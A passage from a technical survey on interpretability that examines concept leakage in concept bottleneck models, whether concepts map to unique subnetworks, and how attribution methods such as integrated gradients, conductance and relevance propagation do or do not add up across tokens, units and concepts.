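The 80.1 per cent accuracy is lower than the 86.9 per cent that would come from always naming the most common state for each part of the face. The trained model did detect most of the rarer signs of pain far more often than that rule or random naming would, but it made serious errors on the nose. An extended V shape marks the most severe pain on the scale and occurs only once in 1,941 annotated regions, yet the model reported it for six of the eleven noses in a sample of twelve test photographs. The model classified all six of these sheep as free of pain, and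 in each case the reported V shape counted towards "no pain". The score had come to represent some other feature that pain-free sheep share, which is a form of leakage that the label accuracy did not reveal.

The model also passed information between the eyes, ears and nose before scoring the concepts. Without that step, concept accuracy rose to 91.1 per cent and kappa fell to 0.446. Mixing helped the model assess pain, which shows in the whole face, but it meant that the score for the eye also depended partly on the ear. Transformers mix information between words similarly, so a similar trade-off may apply to text.

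### Scoring concepts token by token

One way to strengthen the link is to give every token its own concept scores and combine them afterwards. Gated concept adapters are small modules, attached to several layers of a transformer, that do this. Let h(t) be the list of numbers that a layer computes at token position t. Leaving out constant terms, the adapter calculates

- raw concept scores: r(t) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ h(t))
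- a gate for each concept: g(t) = σ(W₃ r(t)/τ)
- gated scores: c(t) = g(t) ⊙ r(t)
- pooling weights: α(t) = exp(w · c(t)) / Σ exp(w · c(u)), summed over all positions u
- the layer's concept summary: C = Σ α(t) c(t), summed over all positions t

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, σ is the sigmoid, and τ controls how sharply the gates open and close. W₁, W₂, W₃ and w contain learned weights. For each label, the model takes a weighted average of the layers' summaries, multiplies each concept by a label weight and adds up the results. If a(ℓ) is the weight of layer ℓ and v(j) the label weight of concept j, the logit is, apart from a constant,

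Σ a(ℓ) · α(ℓ,t) · c(ℓ,t,j) · v(j), summed over layers, positions and concepts.

This sum is exact, and each term belongs to one position and one concept. The terms for a given text therefore form a complete table of how much each position contributes to the label through each concept.

The table does not give the effect of removing a token, because the pooling weights depend on the concept scores and must sum to 1. For example, a review might have only two tokens, "rude" with a Service score of −2 and "superb" with a Service score of 0. If the pooling weights are equal, "rude" contributes 0.5 × −2 = −1 and "superb" contributes 0, so Service is −1. Deleting "superb" moves all the weight to "rude". If the score for "rude" stays the same, Service then falls by 1 to −2, even though "superb" contributed 0.

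Concepts affect one another in the same way. The pooling weight of "superb" depends on all of its concept scores, including Food. If a higher Food score raised that weight to 0.75, Service would rise from −1 to −0.5, although nothing about the service had changed. The layer weights a(ℓ) also depend on the concepts, since the model computes them from the layers' summaries. Freezing both sets of weights would make the table's predictions exact for changes to the gated scores, but the predictions would then describe a model with fixed weights rather than the one that made the original prediction.

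By the later layers, h(t) at the position of "rude" contains information from the rest of the review, including "superb". The adapter can therefore show that a Service score arose at that position, but not that it came from the word "rude" alone.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the label depends on the concepts by removing the ten that most supported it. On a dataset of 28 emotions, this lowered the label's probability by 0.28, compared with 0.001 for ten random concepts. They removed the concepts after pooling, so the test doesn't measure how the concepts depend on the tokens. A version trained without any of the penalties meant to keep the concepts distinct showed a larger difference, 0.37, so a strong effect doesn't show that a concept is meaningful.

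The loss in accuracy varied with the task. On emotions, the macro F1 score fell from 0.523 for an ordinary RoBERTa model to 0.459 for a concept model, or to 0.509 when the adapters were added to a frozen model that had already learned the task. On news topics, the fully trained concept model had an accuracy of 94.4 per cent, compared with 94.8 per cent for RoBERTa. None of these models learned from concept labels. Language models named the concepts afterwards, using the phrases that activated them most, and Ranjbar and colleagues warn that some of the names are too broad or misleading.

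### Tying concepts to highlighted text

ECO-Concept, the method that Sun and colleagues compared with SparseCBM, links words to concept scores more simply. It computes an attention score between 0 and 1 for each concept and token, and a concept's activation is the unweighted sum of its scores over the tokens. A linear layer turns these sums into the label, so token positions contribute additively to the label. The method has no pooling weights to redistribute when a word is deleted, but the deletion can still change the other tokens' scores because the text encoder reads each token in context.

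ECO-Concept also trains a concept's scores to match its meaning. GPT-4o describes the concept based on ten texts in which it is most active. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the description to highlight the relevant words in other texts. A penalty then pulls the concept's attention scores towards 1 on highlighted words and towards 0 elsewhere. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, the penalty pulls all the concept's scores towards 0. A Service concept that responded to "superb" in a sentence about pasta would incur a penalty if GPT-4o-mini had not highlighted the word.

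On restaurant reviews, ECO-Concept predicted 69.7 per cent of the ratings correctly, slightly more than RoBERTa alone. People who were shown four examples found the one that did not belong to the concept 77 per cent of the time with ECO-Concept and 67 per cent of the time with the best alternative. Only 60 per cent of ECO-Concept's concepts for these reviews had a clear meaning. These tests measure whether people can understand the concepts, so a concept could pass them even if the amount of attention it gave to the right words leaked information about the label.

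### Selecting concepts for their effect

A third approach starts from a trained classifier. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) noticed that many automatically discovered concepts could be removed with little effect on the prediction. Their method, HI-Concept, learns directions in the classifier's hidden layer, along with a small network that reconstructs the layer from them. They define a concept's impact as the average change in the output when they set its value to zero, and training rewards larger impacts.

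With BERT on film reviews, the average impact was 0.104, compared with 0.050 for ConceptSHAP, an earlier method without this reward. Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to choose the words that mattered most in 100 news articles. HI-Concept gave the chosen words an average score of 0.83, and ConceptSHAP gave them 0.41. The comparison leaves out words nobody chose, so a method that scored every word highly would also have done well.

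Selecting concepts for impact makes an explanation less likely to consist of concepts the classifier doesn't use, as happened with the sheep. It doesn't protect against leakage and may encourage it, since a concept that simply encoded the predicted label would have the greatest impact. Results from Ranjbar and colleagues' comparison on news topics point in this direction. Removing HI-Concept's top concepts had by far the largest effect, but its concepts were also the most strongly correlated with one another. The method also doesn't link concepts to tokens itself, so when a concept describes the whole text, Zhao and colleagues use a separate attribution technique to trace it back to words.

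### When an unrelated word is relevant

A defender of these models can reply that no list of words can fully specify what a concept should depend on. "Superb" describes the service in "the waiter was superb", and soup that arrives cold may be a sign of slow service, even though "cold" is a food word. A good reader uses such clues, so a Service score that changed only with words like "waiter" and "rude" would be worse.

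Raman and colleagues partly accept this. If a concept depends on the entire input, its region is the entire input, and no model can violate its locality. But anyone could then excuse any result by enlarging the region afterwards. Their definition also relies on which features predict the concept. In a town where every restaurant with superb food has good service, "superb" predicts Service perfectly. Human readers must therefore mark which words in each text bear on the concept before anyone tests the model.

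If context explains the effect of "superb", the effect should depend on what the word describes. It should raise Service in "waiter superb, pasta bland" but not in "pasta superb, waiter rude". In the small network it adds 0.5 to Service in both, so context does not explain the effect. To test a real model, people can rewrite reviews to change the opinion of the food but not the account of the service. If readers agree that the service is the same but the Service score changes, the score depends on something other than the service. Reviews that combine good food with bad service provide another test, because a model that relies on the usual correlation between food and service quality will make more Service errors on them.

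Another test compares two predictions of the rating, one from the human concept label alone and one that also uses the model's concept score. A word that only helps the model recognise bad service should not improve the second prediction, because the human label already records that the service was bad. An improvement suggests leakage, but a soft score can also improve the prediction without leakage. A human label of "negative" covers both a slow waiter and an abusive one, and a score that separates them predicts the rating better using only information about the service. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that experts might split the concept into finer ones in such cases. Comparing scores across the rewritten reviews can distinguish the two explanations, since a score that reflects only how bad the service was will stay the same when the food changes.

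## Whether a concept has one subnetwork of its own

Even if a concept score depends on the right words, an explanation must also identify which parts of the network turn those words into the score. SparseCBM uses one mask per concept for this. A phrase like "the Food subnetwork" suggests that only one set of weights could produce the Food score, and researchers can test that claim.

### Four properties

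A subnetwork is sufficient for a task if it can do the task with the rest of the network switched off, and necessary if the rest of the network can't do the task without it. It is specific if removing it doesn't affect the network's other tasks. It is unique if no other subnetwork passes the same tests. Researchers can check this by repeating the search from another starting point or, in a very small network, by testing every possible subnetwork.

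In the network from the four-word review, these properties can occur separately. Suppose Food counts as favourable when its score is above 0.75, and every test review mentions pasta. The Food score is then 0.5 without "superb" and 2.0 with it, so the verdict is favourable exactly when the review contains "superb".

| Units | Food verdict correct with these Food units alone | Food verdict fails without them | Service score unchanged without them |
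|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | no | yes |
| h2 | yes | no | no |
| h1 and h2 | yes | yes | no |

Units h1 and h2 are separate parts of the network and each is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Removing both destroys the verdict, but it also lowers Service from −2.0 to −2.5 in the four-word review, so the pair isn't specific. No subset of the three units has all four properties.

Units h1 and h2 also differ in a way that the test reviews don't show. If a review contains "superb" but doesn't mention pasta, the full network gives Food a score of 1.5 and h2 alone gives 1.0, both favourable, but h1 alone gives 0.5, which is unfavourable.

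Inside SparseCBM, necessity and specificity hold almost by definition. Food's activation comes only from Food's masked network, so switching that network off removes Food and nothing else. (Deleting a weight that two masks share could affect both concepts.) Both properties are harder to establish for the dense network the weights came from. If someone deleted the Food mask's weights from it, the remaining three quarters might still predict the food rating correctly, or might fail at everything. Tan and colleagues' accuracy tables are evidence only about sufficiency.

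### Counting the subnetworks that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used exhaustive search to test whether an explanation is unique. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. With the "where-then-what" strategy, they find a subnetwork that reproduces the output and then work out what its parts compute. With "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then look for parts of the network whose values match its steps, even when values from another input are swapped in. SparseCBM starts from named concepts but evaluates its masks by their outputs, as in where-then-what.

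The main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the neuron's activation. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per subnetwork.

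For what-then-where, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing the algorithms' steps in the network that passed the swapping test perfectly. Each algorithm had at least one such placement, so by this test, the same trained network computes XOR by two different sequences of steps.

Some of the 85 subnetworks may differ only by a connection that has little effect. Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity or sparsity did not single out one explanation. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it has one more neuron.

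When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one interpreted subnetwork, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. These counts are too low because the search skipped subnetworks that kept most of the network.

Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. A language model also does many tasks with the same weights, so it may have fewer valid explanations too. However, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers, which contain only ten neurons.

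A training run returns one mask without showing how many others would have passed, and a model with 85 million weights has too many possible masks to test them all. SparseCBM ranks weights by a formula, so two runs on the same backbone might well give similar masks. That would show only that the procedure is repeatable, because a different formula could select different weights that predict Food equally well.

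### Subnetworks that behave unlike the whole

A subnetwork can also do a job that the full network doesn't, or do the same job differently. This risk depends partly on what the mask can remove. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as attention heads, while unstructured pruning, which SparseCBM uses, removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) avoided unstructured pruning in *The Heuristic Core* partly because of a 2023 finding by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, which they describe as showing that it can be flexible enough to find subnetworks that behave completely differently from the original model. Choosing which of millions of weights to keep is in effect a form of training, so the mask may create an ability instead of locating one.

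Structured pruning has a milder version of the same problem. Bhaskar and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, froze it, and then pruned half of its prunable components with each of 12 random seeds. All 12 subnetworks came within about 3 points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary test sentences, so all would pass a reasonable test of sufficiency.

The subnetworks' accuracy varied widely on sentences where shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply that the actor ran, but a model that only checks for shared words would predict that it does. On sentences like this, the subnetworks scored between 4.1 and 50.2 per cent, while the full model scored 33.0. Another set swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". The subnetwork that scored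 50.2 per cent on the "if" sentences scored only 19.5 on the swapped ones, while a different subnetwork scored 18.0 and 41.4. Neither resembles the full model, which scored 86.7 per cent on the swapped sentences.

All 12 subnetworks shared nine attention heads. The same nine also appeared in 12 sparser subnetworks, which got 74 to 76 per cent of the ordinary sentences right but failed almost completely on the harder ones. Four of the nine heads mainly link words that occur in both sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore describe the nine as a "heuristic core" that computes simple features such as word overlap.

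Removing one of these heads from the full model lowered its accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7 to 45.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary sentences barely changed. Removing three lowered accuracy on swapped sentences to 3.6 per cent. The heads that produce the shortcut in a small subnetwork also supply information that other heads use to overcome it. A name that fits a subnetwork in isolation may therefore misdescribe what the same parts do in the full network.

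A second BERT model, trained to recognise paraphrased questions, had a corresponding core of eight heads, five of which were also in the first model's core. Bhaskar and colleagues found broadly similar results in RoBERTa and in GPT-2, an early family of text-generating models, but they warn against extending these results to models with 7 billion weights or more.

### Removing a subnetwork

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) trained masks over GPT-2's weights with an objective that included both necessity and specificity. Each mask targeted a small set of facts, such as "a house is a building". It was trained to select the fewest weights whose removal would make the model unsure of those facts without changing its predictions for other facts or ordinary text.

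They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct word a lower probability. In the smallest GPT-2, removing about 1.4 per cent of the weights in the upper layers raised the average perplexity on one collection of facts from 162 to 753, while perplexity on other facts hardly changed. Removing the same number of weights at random raised perplexity on the chosen facts by only 24. Masks that removed whole neurons suppressed the chosen facts even more strongly, but they were not specific to those facts, because they damaged other facts more than random removal did.

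When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for the same facts with another random seed, they got almost entirely different weights. Of all the weights in either of two masks, only 3 to 4 per cent were in both. Random masks of this size would be expected to share less than 1 per cent, so the overlap is more than chance, but it is far less than if the facts were stored in a single set of weights. Neuron masks overlapped more, by 34 to 44 per cent.

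Removing one mask raised perplexity by 379 on average, whereas removing three masks for the same facts together raised it by 1,984. Removing a single mask had evidently left some of the knowledge in place. This suggests that the facts do not depend on a simple chain, in which nearly separate subnetworks can all be necessary. Removing only the weights that all three masks shared raised perplexity by just 8, so those weights hardly mattered, although in BERT the parts common to repeated searches were essential.

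Overlap between runs is more informative when compared with overlap between different tasks. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, made this comparison using tasks that combine two subtasks. In one, an image network must find the odd one out of four pictures. The other three each show one shape inside another and touching it, so the network has to detect both "inside" and "contact". They froze the trained network, learned a mask for each subtask, and tested each subnetwork alone and the network without it. They did the same with BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, using sentences in which two words had to agree in number.

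When run alone, each subnetwork did better on its own subtask than on the other. The removal tests gave less uniform results. In image networks trained on "inside" and "number" (how many shapes there are), removing either subnetwork mainly harmed its own subtask. In networks trained on "number" and "contact", removing the "contact" subnetwork mainly harmed "contact", but removing the "number" subnetwork did not mainly harm "number", even though that subnetwork was sufficient for the subtask. The network seemed to compute "number" more diffusely.

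In one of the models where both subtasks passed, Lepori and colleagues found relatively high overlap between masks for the same subtask and low overlap between masks for different subtasks. This pattern would justify speaking of a Food subnetwork and a Service subnetwork.

However, the method makes this outcome more likely. For each subtask, Lepori and colleagues tried many mask settings and kept the one whose removal produced the most selective damage on validation examples. To check whether the search itself could produce such results, they also ran the procedure on networks with random weights. Three of the results for one image architecture did not differ significantly from those for the random networks.

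### Recurrence and specificity in larger language models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reported removal tests on five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard science questions.

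For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples and paired each with an altered version with a different answer. They scored a unit by how much its activation changed between the two versions, multiplied by an estimate of how much the answer depended on the unit. They used two methods to make this estimate. EAP-IG averages gradients over points between the two inputs, and RelP passes relevance back through the layers by fixed rules. The top-scoring 10 per cent of units formed each example's circuit, and units in at least half of the example circuits formed the task's circuit.

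They did this at two levels of detail. The coarser level has 234 to 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the other main part of each transformer layer) per model. The finer level has 229,376 to 350,208 individual neurons from the feed-forward blocks.

Three measures describe the resulting circuits. Recurrence is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity compares removing the circuit with removing a random set of the same size and composition, on 200 new examples. If the full model's accuracy is 100 per cent, and it falls to 80 per cent after random removal and 30 per cent after circuit removal, necessity is (80 − 30)/100 = 0.5. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

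| Units | Scoring method | Median recurrence | Mean necessity | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The last two columns show the two ways Li and Subramani removed a unit, which were setting its activation to zero and replacing the activation with its average over altered inputs. The overall pattern was the same for both.

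Circuits made of components recur from one example to the next, but they are hardly specific to a task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task about as much as removing its own. The circuits consist largely of the same parts. In the base Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of every text.

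Li and Subramani also removed the shared and unshared parts of component circuits separately, using stricter circuits that kept only the components found in every example. Only addition had unshared parts that were clearly specific to it. When these were removed, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent. Removing the unshared parts of any other task's circuit reduced accuracy on the remaining tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

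Neuron circuits are much more specific, but the neurons in a task's circuit make up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for a typical example. A fixed list of neurons for a task would therefore omit most of the neurons that scored highly for a particular text. Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse autoencoder on one model and found much the same trade-off.

Some tasks were exceptions to the averages. Removing the neuron circuit for the name task did not change the model's accuracy on that task. Circuits for true-or-false expressions also had low necessity, perhaps because some models were not much better than chance to begin with.

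The scoring method affected which parts were included in a circuit more than the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23 per cent of their combined parts, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Any one of these circuits presented as the model's mechanism for addition would therefore reflect the scoring method as well as the model.

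These results concern circuits in existing models, whereas SparseCBM trains a classifier around its masks, so the percentages don't apply to it directly. The tasks also differ from each other more than restaurant concepts do. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped except between the easy and hard science questions, and rating food and rating service may be more like that pair than like science and addition.

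### What pruning does to concepts and saliency maps

Removing weights can change what the remaining ones represent, even when accuracy stays the same. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, examined this in ResNet-18, an image classifier, using a ten-class dataset. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 84.2 per cent before pruning and 84.0 per cent after losing 70 per cent of its weights.

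They first looked at saliency maps, the image counterpart of token scores. Light pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. The effect peaked at about 10 per cent pruning for plain gradients and 20 per cent for integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of inputs leading up to the image. They then tested the maps' faithfulness by removing pixels, highest-scoring first, and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. Plain gradients did best at about 20 per cent pruning and integrated gradients at 50 to 70 per cent.

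Suwal and colleagues extracted concepts for the "parachute" class with CRAFT, which groups recurring patterns in a network's activations and ranks the groups by their effect on the output. Before pruning, the top concepts were clear, such as bright canopies against blue sky, and they stayed mostly intact at 10 and 20 per cent pruning. From 30 per cent onwards, parachute features increasingly appeared alongside water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. At 70 per cent, the top concept still included parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant.

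The concepts had begun to blur at 30 per cent pruning, even though accuracy was highest there, at 85.6 per cent. But the evidence about concepts is thin, since it comes from visual inspection of one class without a numerical score. Suwal and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Jonathan Frankle and David Bau, who found that a larger image network kept most of its recognisable concepts under heavy pruning.

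With four concepts, SparseCBM removes at least 75 per cent of the weights for each one, more than the highest level in the ResNet-18 study. This doesn't imply that SparseCBM's concepts are blurred, because the studies differ in several ways. SparseCBM prunes language models rather than an image network, and it selects weights by their estimated effect on a concept's loss rather than by their size. It also trains each concept on human labels, while CRAFT extracts whatever patterns the network contains. SparseCBM's concept accuracy is close to that of the dense bottleneck, which is direct evidence that the labelled concepts survive pruning. Accuracy doesn't show whether the features inside each subnetwork remain distinct, but comparing them at several levels of sparsity could test this.

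### When several subnetworks are valid

Several valid subnetworks may accurately reflect how a network works. A network with spare capacity can compute the same thing in two places, as h1 and h2 do, and an explanation that mentions both is more faithful than one that mentions only one. Li and Subramani suggest that shared parts may be general-purpose operations that help a model handle unfamiliar tasks, so sharing is not necessarily a defect either.

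An explanation can also be useful without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation need only predict what the network does or help people control it. The statement "Unit h1 is enough for the Food verdict" correctly predicts the result of an experiment on reviews that mention pasta, and so does the same statement about h2. The two statements conflict only if each is taken to mean that the rest of the network plays no part.

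This defence is sound where the predictions have been checked, but people usually want to rely on an explanation beyond those cases. The 12 pruned BERT models agreed closely on ordinary sentences, but someone who took one of them as the explanation could have badly misjudged the full model on harder sentences. Controlling a network also demands more of an explanation than predicting its output. If a developer switched off h1 to stop the network from rating the food favourably, h2 would still produce a favourable rating.

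Further tests can rule out some candidates but may still leave more than one. The 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed every intervention test on the steps they described. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and give causal evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter. They leave open whether this standard would always produce a single explanation.

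A report on one prediction should therefore refer to "a" subnetwork for the concept, unless a search has ruled out the alternatives. It should name the network that contains the subnetwork, the kind of part the mask selects, and the method, random seed and size limit used to find it. It should give the results of keeping only the subnetwork and of removing it, for this concept and for the others, next to the results for random subnetworks of the same size. It should also state how much the subnetworks from repeated searches overlap and how active the selected parts are on this text, because a fixed mask contains neither piece of information.

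For the four-word review, the entry for Food can be short. The verdict stays favourable if either h1 or h2 is removed, but not if both are. Removing h2 also lowers Service by 0.5, and h1 can't replace h2 in reviews that don't mention pasta.

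## Scores that add up across tokens, units and concepts

The token, unit and concept scores of the four-word review all sum to 1.0 because every step of that network is linear. A single nonlinear step is enough to disrupt these sums. If the network passes Food through a sigmoid, as SparseCBM does with its concepts, Food's activation rises from 0.5 for an empty review to 0.881 for the full one. "Pasta" and "superb" together account for that increase of 0.381.

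Gradient times input, a common way to score the two words, multiplies each input value by the slope of the output with respect to that input. Food equals 0.5 pasta + 1.5 superb, and the sigmoid's slope at 2.0 is 0.105, so the two scores sum to 2.0 × 0.105 = 0.210. The remaining 0.171 goes to neither word because the method uses only the slope at 2.0, while the sigmoid's slope starts at 0.25 when Food is zero and falls as Food rises.

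### Integrated gradients

In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input. For an input x, a baseline x′ and an output F, the score of token i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂F/∂x(i) dα,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and the slope is the one at the point x′ + α(x − x′). All the tokens move from their baseline values to their actual values together. Between 0 and 2.0 the sigmoid's average slope is 0.381/2.0 = 0.190, so "pasta" scores 0.5 × 0.190 = 0.095 and "superb" scores 1.5 × 0.190 = 0.286. These sum to 0.381. (In a language model each token enters as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the token's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers.)

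The token scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) for any smooth function. When α increases slightly, each token moves a small distance, and the output changes by the slope for each token times that distance, summed over all tokens. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives F(x) − F(x′). Software can only average the slope at a limited number of points, so the computed scores add up to this difference only approximately. In this example, four evenly spaced points ending at the actual input give 0.343, and 50 give 0.378. A large gap is a sign that the calculation needs more points.

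These scores do not equal the effect of deleting a word. Deleting "superb" lowers the Food activation by 0.258, but its score is 0.286. Deleting "pasta" lowers it by 0.063, but its score is 0.095. Integrated gradients therefore gives scores that sum to the same total at every level (additive consistency), but does not guarantee that they match the effects of interventions such as deletion (interventional consistency).

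The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a review that mentions pasta without praising it, "pasta" scores 0 and "superb" scores 0.258. Both answers are correct because they explain different changes. Language models often lack a good baseline for a missing word. An embedding of zeros or a padding token is a common choice, but most models never learn to treat either as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. This avoids the problem because the model was trained to fill in masked words.

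Training either replaces a token with the mask or leaves it alone, so the model is never trained on an embedding between the two, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole line from the mask to the token as passing through states the model was trained on. The model's behaviour at these intermediate points can determine how integrated gradients divides the credit. The earlier classifier, which needs only one of "superb" and "delicious", can be written as s + d − sd or as s + d(1 − s)³, where s and d are 1 when those words are present and 0 otherwise. The two functions agree on every possible review. For a review with both words, integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 under the first function, but gives "superb" 0.75 and "delicious" 0.25 under the second. The Shapley value gives each word 0.5 under both functions because it uses only inputs in which each word is either fully present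 or absent.

### Conductance

Conductance, which Kedar Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, extends integrated gradients to units inside the network. The conductance of unit u is

Cond(u) = Σ (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ (∂F/∂u) · (∂u/∂x(i)) dα, summed over the tokens i.

The formula replaces the slope from token to output with the slope from token to unit multiplied by the slope from unit to output. Each term is the part of a token's score that passes through that unit. For the Food activation, "pasta" contributes 0.095 through h1, while "superb" contributes 0.095 through h1 and 0.190 through h2. Each unit's conductance is therefore 0.190, and the two sum to 0.381.

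The totals match because of the chain rule. If all the information reaches the output through one layer, summing the product of the two slopes over its units gives the full slope from the token to the output. Summing the terms for one token then gives its integrated gradient, and summing all the terms gives the change in the output. Transformers have shortcut connections that carry information around their attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the conductances of a layer's heads won't sum to the total unless the calculation also counts what goes through the shortcut.

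Concepts can replace units in the formula. Suppose the small network passes both concepts through sigmoids and gives them label weights of 1 and 0.5. Its label score is 0.940, compared with 0.75 for an empty review. The following table divides up the difference, with rounded values.

| Token | Through Food | Through Service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |
| superb | 0.286 | 0.048 | 0.333 |
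| waiter | 0 | −0.048 | −0.048 |
| rude | 0 | −0.190 | −0.190 |
| Sum | 0.381 | −0.190 | 0.190 |

Scores like these could replace SparseCBM's unsigned token scores. The conductance of each unit in the Service subnetwork would also measure how much that unit mattered for this review, which a fixed mask cannot do.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no baseline and only one backward pass. It treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, describe its conservation rule, under which each layer, component or even single unit must redistribute all the relevance it receives to the layer below. In a linear layer, the share of input i is

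R(i) = Σ [x(i)w(i,j) / Σ x(i′)w(i′,j)] · R(j).

The outer sum runs over the units j in the layer above, and the sum in the denominator runs over the inputs i′ to unit j. In the original network, without sigmoids, Service is 0.5 h2 + h3 = 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.0, and it contributes −1.0 to the logit. Of this relevance, h2 receives (0.5/−2.0) × (−1.0) = 0.25 and h3 receives (−2.5/−2.0) × (−1.0) = −1.25. These shares equal the contributions through Service calculated from the weights.

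In nonlinear networks the results can differ from integrated gradients. The scores add up to the output itself rather than its difference from a baseline. The usual rule for a function of a single number, such as the sigmoid, passes its relevance through unchanged. Food's activation of 0.881 then splits into 0.220 for "pasta" and 0.661 for "superb", although the activation would be 0.5 without either word.

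The division in the rule also produces very large scores when large contributions cancel. Suppose one word raises a concept's value by 5.0 and another lowers it by 4.9, leaving 0.1. The sigmoid turns this into an activation of 0.525. The rule gives the first word 5.0/0.1 × 0.525 = 26.2 and the second −25.7. The scores sum to 0.525 as required, but no word can raise an activation by 26 when activations lie between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients gives 1.25 and −1.22, which are also large compared with the total change of 0.025. Implementations of relevance propagation often add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the scores smaller but loses some relevance at each step.

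### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input is a form of relevance propagation, which makes it possible to check whether each part of a network loses or adds relevance. They find two parts of transformers that do not conserve relevance.

One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. The numbers 3 and 1, for example, become 1 and −1. Doubling both numbers doesn't change the result, because the standard deviation doubles too. But the sum of gradient-times-input scores measures exactly this kind of change, in which all the inputs grow in proportion, so it is zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the relevance below the layer equals the relevance above it times

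1 − Var/(ε + Var),

where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance survives.

The other is attention, where gradient times input can create relevance. An attention head outputs a weighted average of token values, and the weights themselves depend on the tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1, and each token's attention score is its value times a query of 1. The softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1, gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.76. Gradient times input gives the tokens 1.09 and 0.09 and the query 0.42, for a total of 1.60, which exceeds the output by 0.84. It counts the tokens once for their values and again for their effect on the weights. Under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, Ali and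 colleagues prove that this excess is twice the covariance between attention scores and values, times the slope of the final output. The formula also holds in this example, where the covariance is 0.42.

Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants when calculating the explanation. In the attention example, the tokens then receive 0.88 and −0.12, which sum to 0.76. In the normalisation example, if the final output is the first normalised number, the inputs 3 and 1 receive 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1. Implementing this only requires stopping gradients through these two quantities and then running gradient times input as usual. Ali and colleagues tested the repaired method on film reviews, tweets, images and molecules by adding or removing inputs in order of relevance, and report that it did better than the alternatives on most tasks.

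Restoring the total doesn't make each share right. In the normalisation example, changing the 3 to 2.5 leaves the output at 1, and changing it to 0 lowers the output by 2. The score of 1.5 predicts neither result. Freezing the attention weights also leaves out a token's effect on where a head attends. If the word "not" matters only because it makes a head attend to a different word, it gets no relevance through that head.

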